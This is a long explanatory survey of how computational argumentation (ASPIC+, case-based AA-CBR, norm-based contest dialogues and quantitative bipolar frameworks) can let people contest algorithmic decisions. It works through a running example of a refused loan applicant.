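Whoever assigns values to arguments also influences the outcome. Five years of punctual payments are evidence of low risk, so her argument could be said to promote caution as well as fairness. If the bank labelled it only as "fairness", any argument from caution would defeat it. *Preference-based argumentation* generalises Bench-Capon's theory so that one argument can promote several values, but someone still has to decide which ones.

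### Attacking a premise, an inference or a conclusion

An abstract framework does not explain why the contract attacks the refusal, or why the bank's file doesn't attack the contract in return. Structured argumentation derives the attacks from the contents of the arguments. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* is a tutorial on one such approach, ASPIC+, in which a designer supplies a logical language, premises and inference rules. An argument is a tree that leads from premises through rules to a conclusion. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules create only a presumption. An attack can target ordinary premises but not axioms.

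The bank's argument might start from the ordinary premise that her contract is temporary and use two defeasible rules:

- d1: temporary contract ⇒ unstable income
- d2: unstable income ⇒ refuse

This gives her three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | What it targets | Her objection |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | "My contract is permanent." |
| Undercutting | A defeasible inference | "Rule d2 doesn't apply to people who have paid punctually for five years." |
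| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible inference | "I have paid punctually for five years, so you should approve me." |

Her payment history appears twice in the table, and the form of attack she chooses affects whether it succeeds. Underminers and rebuttals fail if the part they attack is stronger than they are, according to an ordering of arguments that the designer also supplies. Undercutters succeed whatever the ordering, so she would do better to argue that d2 doesn't apply to her. But she needs a premise or rule implying that a good payment record suspends d2, and the bank may not have included one.

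Writing out the structure also exposes an unstated assumption in the four-argument dispute. If the bank's file records "temporary" and her contract records "permanent", and both are ordinary premises, each undermines the other. The attack runs only from the contract to the refusal because someone has assumed that a signed contract is better evidence than the file. Without such a preference, the two claims tie and the grounded extension contains neither.

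A designer can prevent some objections. If the bank enters its own records as axioms, nobody can undermine them. Strict rules also block some objections. In an example from Leofante and colleagues, a lender refuses anyone without continuous employment. If that rule is strict, a woman who took parental leave can attack only the finding that her employment was not continuous, not the refusal or the step that leads to it. ASPIC+ lets the designer decide which premises are axioms and which rules are strict, so using it does not by itself make a system contestable.

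The ordering can also change the verdict. The tutorial gives the example of a professor who snores in a library. The library counts snoring as misbehaviour and denies access to people who misbehave, but it lets professors keep their access. Suppose the rule about denying access is the strongest, followed by the rule about professors and then the rule about snoring. Suppose also that it is less certain that he snored than that he is a professor. He loses his access under the last-link principle, which compares only the final rules of the two arguments, but keeps it under the weakest-link principle, which compares all their uncertain elements.

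The tutorial reports the view that the last-link principle suits legal and other normative rules, while the weakest-link principle suits reasoning about facts. A loan refusal involves both kinds of reasoning, since d1 is a generalisation about the world and d2 is a policy. Suppose the bank ranks d2 above a rule that punctual payers should get loans, ranks that rule above d1, and trusts its payment records more than its employment data. The last-link principle then favours refusing the loan, and the weakest-link principle favours approving it.

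Assumption-based argumentation, which Bondarenko, Toni and Kowalski developed in the 1990s, has only one kind of attack. Rules may rely on assumptions, each assumption has a contrary, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other uses. The bank's first rule might become "a temporary contract means unstable income, assuming the applicant is typical". The applicant could then attack the inference by showing that she isn't typical. This works only if the rule contains a suitable assumption. *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning*, by De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, presents a method for learning such frameworks from examples and background knowledge, which would reduce the number of rules people have to write.

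### Objecting from precedent

The applicant might also object that the bank has lent to people like her. In abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), past decisions become arguments. *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) represents each past case as a set of factors with an outcome. It adds a default argument with no factors, whose outcome holds if nothing is known about a person.

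A past case (X, o) attacks another case or the default, (Y, o′), if and only if their outcomes differ, X contains all of Y and at least one further factor, and no past case with outcome o has a factor set strictly between Y and X. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks. The new case gets the default outcome if the grounded extension contains the default argument, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

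Suppose the bank has three past cases, its file still lists the applicant's income as unstable, and the default is to approve.

| Person | Factors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | Unstable income | Refused |
| Boyd | Unstable income, punctual payments | Approved |
| Cole | Unstable income, punctual payments, heavy debts | Refused |
| The applicant | Unstable income, punctual payments, new contract | ? |

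Ames's case attacks the default, Boyd's case attacks Ames's, and Cole's case attacks Boyd's. Cole's case doesn't attack the default directly, because Ames's already does so with fewer factors. The applicant has no heavy debts, so her case attacks Cole's. The grounded extension starts with her case, which nothing attacks, then adds Boyd's case and finally the default, so the bank should approve her.

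The chain of attacks also gives the bank an explanation it could put in a letter. The bank approves people by default. Ames's refusal counts against approving the applicant, but Boyd had the same unstable income, paid punctually and got a loan. Cole's refusal counts against relying on Boyd, but Cole had heavy debts and the applicant does not.

She would still get the loan if the default were to refuse, because her only nearest case is Boyd's. A nearest case is a past case whose factors are all present in the new case, provided that no other such case has all of those factors and more. Čyras and colleagues prove that when there is only one nearest case, it determines the outcome whatever the default.

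When the nearest cases disagree, the outcome depends on the default and can be the opposite of it. Suppose the bank finds a past case in which it refused Drew, who had paid punctually and also had a new contract. Boyd's and Drew's cases are now both nearest to hers. If the default is approval, Drew's case attacks the default and nothing attacks Drew's case, so the bank refuses her the loan. If the default is refusal, Boyd's case attacks the default and survives, so she gets the loan. In both versions, the side that relies on the default bears the burden of proof and loses if a single precedent against it goes unattacked.

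If Drew's case is left out and the bank corrects the applicant's file by removing "unstable income", her case attacks those of Ames, Boyd and Cole, which all have that factor, so only the default remains. If the default is to refuse, she loses the loan because the bank corrected an error that counted against her. This happens because factors in AA-CBR have no direction, so the method does not record that an unstable income is bad for an applicant. For the same reason, she could not rely on the case of someone with heavy debts whom the bank had approved, although her own claim would be even stronger.

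*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) examines another problem, inconsistent precedents, in a more general version of AA-CBR. Suppose the bank approves by default, and has approved one person whose only recorded factor was an unstable income but refused another with the same record. The two cases attack each other, so neither enters the grounded extension. The refusal also attacks the default, so the default is excluded too. A third person with the same record would then be refused because the bank's earlier decisions conflict.

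Paulino-Passos and Toni also prove that recording a decision the method had already predicted can change its prediction for someone else. A bank that followed its precedents exactly could still change the next applicant's chances by adding the previous applicant's case to the collection. Their modified version avoids this and also handles contradictory cases. It gives the same results as running the original method on only the past cases that are "surprising" and "sufficient".

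Someone must first describe every case in terms of factors, and later versions are meant to reduce that work. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) uses decision trees to learn which past cases are relevant. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) combines AA-CBR with a neural network, and *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models to apply AA-CBR to cases not yet divided into factors. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) lets cases support as well as attack one another. An applicant who objects to a learned factor would have to contest both the precedent and the model that found the factor.

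### How hard the computation is

The grounded extension is easy to compute because every round that changes the set adds at least one argument, so n arguments need at most n rounds. If no chain of attacks leads back to its starting point, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension, and Bench-Capon gives an algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of attacks. AA-CBR produces frameworks of this kind as long as no two past cases have the same factors but different outcomes.

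Preferred extensions are harder to work with when attacks form cycles. Bench-Capon reports two results:

- Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete.
- Deciding whether there is only one preferred extension is coNP-complete.

Nobody knows an algorithm that solves either problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension can also be slow, because there may be so many extensions. Twenty unrelated ties, each between two arguments, produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, more than a million.

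Ranking values can make the problem easier. If every cycle contains arguments for at least two values, any full ranking breaks the cycles and leaves one preferred extension, which the linear algorithm finds. But showing that an argument is objectively acceptable may require trying every ranking. Five values have 120 rankings and ten have 3,628,800. Bench-Capon thinks this rarely matters because many disputes involve only two values. A dispute over one loan will probably be small enough for any of these methods.

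### Arguments that nobody entered

A more serious objection is that the calculation covers only the arguments somebody has entered. After the bank's reply about probation, the grounded extension supports refusing her. If her probation ended months ago but she has not entered that argument, the verdict is wrong even though the calculation is correct. An abstract framework also does not check whether an argument is true. If the bank invents the probation period, its reply still defeats her argument about her contract until she answers it.

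The usual reply is that people can add what is missing. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a condition it treats. A doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, and a program recomputes which arguments survive. This may reverse the recommendation. The paper proposes that language models write the candidate arguments and attacks, linking each argument to the text it came from, while a separate formal program decides which ones to accept. A language model might then produce the question about probation before either side raised it.

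This reply has force because a person can change the verdict by adding one argument, without retraining a model or understanding how it works. But the applicant can only answer the bank's argument about probation if somebody tells her about it while the dispute is still open. Since each new argument reversed the verdict, whoever decides when to stop can decide who wins. Rules about turns and deadlines therefore matter as much as the definition of an extension. Vasileiou and colleagues list these rules among the unsolved problems, along with whether people can easily find mistakes in the arguments and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work alone.

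Using a language model to enter the arguments can also introduce new errors. If the model wrongly records that her payment history attacks her own contract, the formal program will correctly compute what follows from that mistake. Vasileiou and colleagues cite work in which language models did well on individual steps of preparing an argumentative essay but did worse when they performed the steps in sequence.

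Even a complete and accurate set of arguments might not contain enough information to settle a dispute. Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Social Argumentation Systems* that an argument in Dung's frameworks is either in an extension or not, whereas other systems give it a numerical strength. In Dung's frameworks, five years of punctual payments therefore count for no more than five months, unless someone adds a preference or a number.

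## Testing a decision against agreed norms in a dialogue

A dispute like the one about the applicant's probation period needs rules about which reasons count and when the exchange ends. Several researchers take the reasons from norms, meaning the laws, policies and standards the operator must follow.

Henin and Le Métayer presented Algocate, an early system of this kind, in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021). As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, people contest a decision by referring to norms and justifications, and an interactive tool generates evidence for and against the decision. If a bank has a norm of lending only to people with stable incomes, both the applicant's challenge and the bank's justification can refer to it.

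### A compliance contract

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposed that every contestable system should come with a "compliance contract", a formal specification of the norms it must obey. A contestation is then a request to verify that the system obeyed those norms in a particular case.

To write the contract, developers and lawyers first list the laws and standards that apply and turn vague phrases into conditions a computer can check. They then express these conditions in a formal language and discuss the result with people inside the organisation and, where possible, with users and regulators.

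Their example is Lufthansa's automated pricing, which raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Customers complained, and the German regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, investigated. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously, but the regulator considered this irrelevant. It cleared the airline because the cheaper fare classes had filled up and the prices within each class were comparable to those of previous years.

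A program can't check whether prices are "comparable". Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest requiring that prices in a fare class stay within 30 per cent of the average for that class, on the same route and day, over the previous five years. This makes the test exact, but somebody had to choose the 30 per cent limit. A customer who thinks a price 29 per cent above the average is abusive would lose under this contract.

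To check a past decision, the operator also needs thorough records. Lufthansa, for example, would need a record of when each fare class sold out. If those records are missing, the operator can sometimes find violations by rerunning the decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that checking only contested decisions, and paying penalties for any violations, may be cheaper than checking every decision. The operator would then miss violations that affect people who never complain, such as many recipients of Australia's robo-debt demands.

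The wording of the contract could decide the loan applicant's case. The bank complied if the norm is to refuse anyone whose file lists an unstable income, but not if the norm is to refuse anyone whose income is actually unstable, provided that a permanent employment contract counts as a stable income. The applicant does little in the check beyond asking for it. Once a regulator has accepted the contract, the bank can dismiss her claim that the refusal was illegal by showing that the system obeyed the norms.

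### Taking turns

Dignum and colleagues give her a larger part. In their dialogue, she and a representative of the operator take turns to put forward arguments, each consisting of a premise and a conclusion in a formal language that both have agreed on. There are three kinds of argument:

- A supposition asserts a conclusion without evidence.
- An association derives a conclusion from premises.
- A perception rests a conclusion on observed facts, in particular the inputs the system used.

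Suppositions are generally the weakest and perceptions the strongest. The other side can dispute a supposition by simply supposing the opposite, which has the same effect as asking "why?" The premises of an association enter the dialogue as suppositions, so the other side can question them the same way.

Dignum and colleagues illustrate these moves with an application for a youth loan. The first five arguments below are theirs, and the sixth is invented.

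| Move | Speaker | Argument | Kind | The refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Representative | Your loan should be refused. | Supposition | Stands |
| 2 | Applicant | It should not be refused. | Supposition | Lacks support |
| 3 | Representative | You can't apply for a youth loan, because you are over 18. | Association | Stands |
| 4 | Applicant | I can, because I am under 25 and unemployed. | Association | Fails |
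| 5 | Representative | Your identity card shows that you are 26. | Perception | Stands |
| 6 | Applicant | You misread the card, which shows that I am 24. | Perception | Fails, if the applicant is believed |

The fourth move succeeds only if the rule about unemployed people under 25 is stronger than the rule about people over 18. The loan conditions may state that the first rule is an exception to the second, or the two sides may have to argue about that as well. The fifth move defeats the applicant's unsupported premise that he is under 25, so the exception no longer applies to him and the rule about people over 18 applies again.

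In the sixth move one perception conflicts with another, so the ranking of the three kinds of argument can't settle the dispute. Dignum and colleagues allow such disputes when the system's input is wrong or the system has perceived it incorrectly, but somebody has to look at the card. If it shows that the applicant is 24, the representative could still question whether the applicant is unemployed, since that is only a supposition.

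Each successful move reverses the verdict. The appeal succeeds if the representative can no longer reverse it, and fails if the applicant can't. All the possible dialogues form a "deliberation argument tree". Its root is the contested decision, its edges are disputes between arguments, and each branch is one dialogue. The end of a branch can also set obligations and permissions. For example, a branch that ends with the sixth move might oblige the lender to correct the applicant's age and reconsider the loan, while one that ends with the fifth might permit it to keep the refusal.

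Dignum and colleagues give seven examples of grounds for an objection. The woman with the permanent contract could use any of them.

| Ground | What she might argue |
|---|---|
| Values | It is unfair to refuse someone who has paid punctually for five years. |
| Norms | Your policy requires you to use up-to-date employment data. |
| Factual error | My contract has been permanent since March. |
| Misapplied norm | You used the rule for self-employed people. |
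| Wrong classification | You counted a new permanent contract as temporary work. |
| Similar case | You lent to someone with the same record as mine. |
| Counterexample | You said that only a long-standing contract shows reliability, but my payments show it too. |

It is less clear how her contract would enter the dialogue. Dignum and colleagues base perceptions on the inputs the system used, and the contract was not one of them. On a strict reading, the bank's outdated entry counts as a perception and her contract does not, although their list clearly allows her to complain of a factual error. A bank using this method would have to let her submit evidence from outside its own file.

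### An automated arbitrator

Michael formalised the approach in *Explanatory Compliance*, a contribution to the Fifth Workshop on Explainable Logic-Based Knowledge Representation (2024). As Dignum and colleagues summarise it, a justification is an explanation that complies with the specification for the system's decisions, such as a set of laws or standards.

*An Automated Arbitrator for Contesting Dialogues* (Ioannou and Michael, 2024) presents a prototype that determines who is winning after each move. The prototype translates the arguments into rules in Prudens, a programming language in which each rule can have a numerical priority. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher number prevails. All suppositions have priority 0, so two opposing suppositions cancel each other out.

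They demonstrate it with a dialogue between a bank officer and a woman whose loan application the bank refused. They give the arbitrator's verdicts after moves 3, 4 and 8, and the other verdicts follow from their rules.

| Move | Speaker | Argument | Verdict on the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | We refuse your application. | Upheld |
| 2 | Applicant | Why? | Needs support |
| 3 | Bank | You have high care-giving obligations and a low credit score. | Upheld |
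| 4 | Applicant | I am a good customer, with an old account and frequent transactions. | Dismissed |
| 5 | Bank | You are not, because your balance has been low for over a year. | Upheld |
| 6 | Applicant | Why is my credit score low? | Needs support |
| 7 | Bank | It is 582. | Upheld |
| 8 | Applicant | It is 590. | Needs support |
| 9 | Bank | Any score below 600 is low. | Upheld |
| 10 | Applicant | Why are my care-giving obligations high? | Needs support |
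| 11 | Bank | You are a woman with two children. | Upheld |
| 12 | Applicant | You should not infer such obligations from gender. | Needs support |

The applicant is right about her credit score, but correcting it gains her only one move in the dialogue. Her question about care-giving is much more useful because it makes the bank reveal that it relied on her gender. She can object to the rule only once she has seen it, as in Leofante and colleagues' parental leave example.

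After the twelfth move, the arbitrator cannot derive that the bank should refuse the applicant a loan, or that it should not. If the bank has nothing to add, the arbitrator dismisses the refusal as unjustified, although the applicant hasn't shown that she should get the loan.

Ioannou and Michael assume that the arbitrator knows the correct priorities, which the two parties may not know, so the demonstration doesn't test whether it can tell who is right. They also stipulate that the bank's credit score of 582 is outdated, and give the applicant's score of 590 priority over it. With the priorities reversed, the applicant's true correction would have had no effect. They don't address how the arbitrator would check such a claim, which the woman with the permanent contract needs it to do.

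The remaining priorities, those of the nine association rules, also fit the script. They run from 11 to 19 in the order in which the rules enter the dialogue, so a later rule always overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. The rule that the bank should not refuse good customers has priority 13, and the rule the bank uses in its third move has priority 11. Swapping these two priorities would make the applicant's fourth move fail.

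Her last argument is about what the bank may consider, but the program stores it as a perception that she does not have the obligations the bank associates with women. This perception has priority 26, so it defeats the bank's inference from her gender, which has priority 18. If the program had stored her objection as a supposition, she would have lost. Stored as an association, it would have needed a priority above 18. In ASPIC+, she could have made the objection as an undercutter, and its priority would not have mattered.

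At first, the prototype could translate only the sentences in the script. Ioannou and Michael then used ChatGPT 4o to match other wordings to the nearest stored meaning. They report consistent results but give no figures, and they did not try the system with real applicants or on a second dispute. So far, people can therefore use their own words only for arguments the system already stores. If an applicant raised a point with no stored equivalent, the language model might record the nearest argument instead, and the arbitrator would judge an argument she had not made.

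### Writing down the norms

Freiesleben and colleagues criticise Algocate because an operator would have to write out all its norms in logic and rank the arguments. The same criticism applies to the arbitrator, which must be given every possible argument and the priority between any two that conflict. The script alone required 33 rules, although 16 of them were suppositions that a program could generate automatically. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They expect their method to work best where regulation is clear and concerns the system's behaviour, with little dependence on the outside world. Loan decisions fit that description less well, because whether someone will repay depends heavily on the outside world.

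In principle, Dignum and colleagues' dialogue needs less preparation. The two sides have to agree on a language, but they can introduce arguments as they go and debate which are stronger. A bank would need only the norms that come up in a given dispute, and would not have to decide in advance how a youth loan, a career break and a new contract interact.

Omissions from the norms will probably affect one side more than the other. If the bank writes the norms, it will probably include its reasons for refusing people, but it may leave out a rule that five years of punctual payments can outweigh an unstable income. The applicant then has no norm to cite, so the incomplete specification can produce a confident verdict against her.

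The demand for a complete ordering is easier to relax. Only conflicting arguments need a ranking, and if two of them tie, the refusal can fail for lack of support. This would favour the applicant whenever her argument was as strong as the bank's. The bank would then have a reason to rank its own arguments higher, so someone outside the bank would need to scrutinise the ranking. Norms can conflict too, for instance if the bank must both lend cautiously and treat its customers fairly. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* models the question of why someone has one obligation despite an apparently conflicting one. It proves that, for a logic of norms, grounded and preferred extensions give the same conclusions as the logic itself. This helps to compute what follows from conflicting norms, but people still have to supply the norms.

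Freiesleben and colleagues avoid much of this work by judging a refusal against the bank's own threshold for the probability of repayment. A threshold is far easier to write down than a system of norms, but it can't express the rule that the bank may not infer care-giving obligations from gender, or show that the bank applied the wrong policy. A formal method needs at least some explicit norms to handle such objections, so the criticism is mainly about how many an operator can realistically write and maintain.

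When the model is a black box, the dialogue can also uphold a decision for a reason the model didn't use. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the bank's representative defends the refusal by arguing that her income is unstable. If the norms allow that reason and she can't refute it, the refusal stands. Dignum and colleagues want to assess both the decision and its explanation, but their dialogue has no step that checks whether the stated reason influenced the model. What-if queries could partly fill this gap by showing whether changing only her postcode would reverse the decision.

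### Who has to prove what

The dialogue places the first burden on the operator. The applicant can make the bank give a reason by supposing the opposite, without offering evidence. She can then question every premise of that reason. Ioannou and Michael's arbitrator also places the final burden on the operator, because it dismisses a refusal that the bank can't support.

Between these two points, the burden moves back and forth. In the third move of the script, the bank restores its refusal by asserting, without evidence, that the applicant has high care-giving obligations and a low credit score. If she doesn't challenge either claim, she loses. Dignum and colleagues designed suppositions this way so that nobody has to justify everything at the start. This saves time when the two sides agree on most of the facts, but it favours applicants who know which premise to question. Requiring the bank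 to support all its premises in its first reply would take longer but protect people who don't know what to ask.

Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether the burden lies with the person who makes a claim or the person who questions it. Rhode (2023) discusses the argument that placing it on the questioner would be dogmatic. In a loan dispute, there is also a practical reason to place it on the bank, which has the file, the model and the lending policy.

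Placing the burden on the bank may not help much if the applicant can't get evidence to answer its replies. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 legal cases and found that people without access to evidence succeeded in only 1 of 11. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and other differences between the cases may explain some of the failures. The paper mainly argues that fairness requires giving people a chance to present evidence, whether or not this changes the outcome. It proposes a right to test a decision with modified inputs without seeing inside the model. The applicant could use such a test to answer the bank if it claimed her contract made no difference.

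A dismissal does not settle whether she gets the loan, because the operator's rules might require it to approve her, reconsider her application or merely write a better justification. In the last case, she could win the dialogue and receive the same refusal with a new reason. Dignum and colleagues could prevent this by adding an obligation to approve or reconsider in every branch where the appeal succeeds, but the institution would have to accept those obligations beforehand.

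### Contesting the list of arguments

An automated arbitrator needs a strict list of the kinds of argument and evidence it accepts. Dignum and colleagues let this list depend on the context of the decision and on the policies and legal norms that govern the institution. They say that people could contest the list itself and that auditors could examine it. In an article for the University of Melbourne, Lyons, Velloso and Miller ask whether people should be able to contest the data, or even the use of an algorithm. An arbitrator that accepted only factual corrections would rule out in advance any challenge to the use of an algorithm.

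Someone who wants to contest the list can't rely on the arbitrator that enforces it. If the arbitrator accepts complaints about employment data but not about payment history, it will reject the applicant's claim that it should also consider her payment record, because that claim is not a complaint about employment data. Adding a category for objections to the list would allow the arbitrator to record her claim, but it would need another norm to decide the claim, and she might object to that norm too. Eventually, a person or body outside the procedure has to decide.

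Aler Tubella and colleagues propose a negotiation stage in which users and regulators can object to norms before the system uses them. But they suggest consulting people outside the organisation only where possible, and the applicant may not discover what is missing from the list of norms until the bank has refused her. A court, regulator or independent reviewer would therefore still have to hear objections to the list after the system is in use.

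If the applicant sends her objection to an auditor while her appeal continues, she may lose the appeal before the auditor decides that payment history should count. The bank could suspend the appeal until then, or agree to reopen it if the list changes. Otherwise her objection might improve the procedure for later applicants but leave her own refusal in place.

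## Weighing arguments by numerical strength

Suppose the auditor agrees that payment history should count. The bank still has to decide how much weight to give five years of punctual payments against an unstable income. A ranking of values or rules doesn't settle that, because it only determines which of two arguments wins. Quantitative argumentation gives every argument a number, then calculates how much its attackers lower that number and its supporters raise it.

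A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of:

- a finite set of arguments
- an attack relation between arguments
- a support relation between arguments, with no pair in both relations
- a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument

An argument's base score is its score before its attackers and supporters are taken into account, and its strength is its score afterwards. A gradual semantics is a rule for calculating strengths.

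### Calculating the strength of an argument

Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced one widely used semantics, DF-QuAD, in 2016. It first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number E:

E = ∏(1 − strength of each attacker) − ∏(1 − strength of each supporter)

If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding product is 1. E is negative when the attackers outweigh the supporters and positive when the supporters outweigh the attackers. DF-QuAD then moves the base score b towards 0 or 1:

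- If E is negative, the strength is b − b × |E|.
- If E is positive, the strength is b + (1 − b) × E.
- If E is zero, the strength is b.

Suppose the argument "approve" has a base score of 0.5. "Income unstable", with a base score of 0.6, attacks it, and "no missed payments", with a base score of 0.4, supports it. E is then (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.2, and the strength of "approve" is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If the bank lends only when this strength is at least 0.5, it refuses the applicant.

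She now adds "contract permanent", with a base score of 0.7, as an attacker of "income unstable".

| Argument | E | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Income unstable | (1 − 0.7) − 1 = −0.7 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18 |
| Approve | (1 − 0.18) − (1 − 0.4) = 0.22 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.61 |

The bank should therefore approve her. The length of her payment record matters too. If she had paid punctually for only five months and the bank gave that record a base score of 0.1, "approve" would reach only 0.46, even with the contract.

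Repeating an argument also increases its effect under this method. Suppose the bank had entered "contract temporary" as a second attacker of "approve", with a base score of 0.6, before she replied. Both attackers come from the same entry in her file, but DF-QuAD counts them as separate reasons, and the strength of "approve" falls from 0.40 to 0.28. In one of Dung's frameworks, a duplicate that is defeated by the same counterargument makes no difference. Somebody therefore has to check that the arguments in a QBAF are distinct.

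### Changing how much an argument counts

The applicant might accept that her income is unstable but still think the bank gives this too much weight. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) represents this kind of disagreement by giving every attack and support a weight between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the attacker's or supporter's strength by this weight before calculating E. If every weight is 1, the result is the same as in an ordinary QBAF, and an attack or support with a weight of 0 has no effect.

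They then define the contestability problem as finding weights that give an argument a desired strength different from its current one. The arguments, the relations between them and the base scores stay fixed.

Take the loan case before she added her contract. Let a be the weight of the attack from "income unstable" and p the weight of the support from "no missed payments". E is (1 − 0.6a) − (1 − 0.4p), so the strength of "approve" is:

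0.5 + 0.2p − 0.3a

The highest attainable strength is 0.7, when p = 1 and a = 0, and the lowest is 0.2, when p = 0 and a = 1. Many strengths in between can result from more than one combination of p and a.

| Weight of unstable income (a) | Weight of payment record (p) | Strength of "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A lender might defend counting unstable income at half weight for an applicant with a good payment record. Ignoring her unstable income entirely, along with most of her payment record, would give the same strength, but it would be an odd way to assess her.

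Two theorems describe the strengths an argument can attain in graphs where no chain of attacks and supports leads back to its starting point. By Theorem 1, an argument reaches its maximum strength when every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It reaches its minimum when attacks on the argument itself have a weight of 1 and its direct supports have a weight of 0, while all other supports in the graph have a weight of 1 and all other attacks 0. The weights elsewhere in the graph make the argument's attackers as strong as possible.

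Theorem 2 establishes that every strength between these two extremes is attainable. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) proved this with the intermediate value theorem in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, an earlier version of the paper. The strength changes continuously with the weights, so it must take every value between its minimum and maximum.

The theorems can also show that an objection cannot succeed. If the bank required a strength of 0.75, the applicant could not get the loan by arguing about how much each consideration should count. She would have to dispute a base score or add an argument that supports either "approve" or "no missed payments". For example, adding an argument with a score of 0.5 in support of "no missed payments" would raise the strength of "no missed payments" from 0.4 to 0.7, and the maximum for "approve" from 0.7 to 0.85. Adding only her contract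 would not be enough, because it attacks "income unstable", and the original maximum for "approve" already assumes that "income unstable" has no effect.

### Finding the weights

In a larger graph, the solutions cannot be read off a formula, so Yin and colleagues calculate how sensitive the argument's strength is to each weight. Their gradient-based attribution for an attack or support is the derivative of the argument's strength with respect to its weight. In the loan case, the attribution is 0.2 for the support and −0.3 for the attack. A small change in the weight the bank gives unstable income therefore affects the strength more than an equal change in the weight it gives her payments.

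Attributions are zero or positive for direct supports and zero or negative for direct attacks. For relations further from the outcome, each attack along the rest of the path reverses the sign, so an attack on an attacker helps. An argument can affect the outcome along several paths, some favourable and some unfavourable. Increasing one weight may then raise the outcome's strength at first and lower it later, so Yin and colleagues guarantee the sign only where all the paths have the same effect.

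*Explaining Arguments' Strength* (2024) instead uses Shapley values from game theory. The method adds the attacks and supports in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the argument's strength when added. These averages add up to the difference between the argument's base score and its strength. The two methods give different results once the applicant's contract is in the graph.

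| Attack or support | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "No missed payments" supports "approve" | +0.20 | +0.200 |
| "Income unstable" attacks "approve" | −0.09 | −0.195 |
| "Contract permanent" attacks "income unstable" | +0.21 | +0.105 |
| Total | | +0.110 |

The Shapley values are better for explaining how "approve" got from 0.5 to 0.61, while the gradients are better for deciding which weight to adjust next. The gradients are also faster to compute, since the time for exact gradients grows in proportion to the size of the graph, whereas an exact Shapley calculation has to consider every subset of the attacks and supports. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* therefore includes a method for approximating the Shapley values.

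The search algorithm of Yin and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the attribution of every attack and support.
2. Multiply each attribution by a step size and add the result to the weight.
3. Reset any weight that has gone below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
4. Recalculate the strength, and stop if it is close enough to the target or the algorithm has reached its maximum number of rounds.

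This version assumes the target is higher than the current strength. Suppose the applicant wants a strength of 0.55, both weights start at 1 and the step size is one third. The support already has its maximum weight, so only the attack's weight changes. Each round lowers it by 0.1 and raises the strength of "approve" by 0.03. After five rounds, the attack's weight is 0.5 and the strength is 0.55. The algorithm reaches this solution because of the starting weights, and doesn't compare it with the others in the table.

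Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic graphs. Their first experiment imitated film recommenders, with 10 to 100 arguments, about as many attacks and supports as arguments, and random scores and weights. They generated 100 graphs of each size and tried three semantics. They always set the target strength halfway between the lowest and highest attainable. The algorithm reached it every time, with average runtimes under 1.5 seconds.

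The second experiment used denser graphs shaped like small neural networks, the largest with 65 arguments and 904 attacks and supports. The algorithm again succeeded every time, and the longest average runtime for any setting was 12.5 seconds.

The success rate of 100 per cent needs some qualification. Yin and colleagues restarted failed searches from a different point, and a few graphs needed up to four attempts. In the first experiment, each earlier argument had a probability of 2/n of being linked to the target argument, where n is the number of arguments. About 13 per cent of the target arguments would therefore have had no attackers or supporters. Their strength can't change, so their "halfway" target was the strength they already had. The experiments show that the search is fast and reliable when a solution exists, but they didn't involve real disputes or people.

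### A film rating that seems out of reach

The paper's main example is a film recommender. Acting and themes support the film, and writing attacks it. The base scores might come from reviews, and the weights represent how much a user cares about each criterion. The film's strength is about 0.83, but the user would prefer 0.3.

No set of weights seems to produce that rating. The example uses a logistic semantics borrowed from neural networks. It takes the log-odds of the film's base score x, ln(x/(1 − x)), adds the weighted strengths of the film's supporters, subtracts those of its attackers and converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1.

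The published strength of the film is 0.826, so its log-odds are about 1.56. Acting has a strength of 0.168 and themes 0.121. Since no weight can exceed 1, removing both supports lowers the log-odds by at most 0.289. Writing has a strength of 0.020, so an attack from it at full weight lowers them by at most another 0.020. This leaves log-odds of about 1.25, or a strength of about 0.78. These changes therefore cannot bring the rating down to 0.3, which would require log-odds of −0.85.

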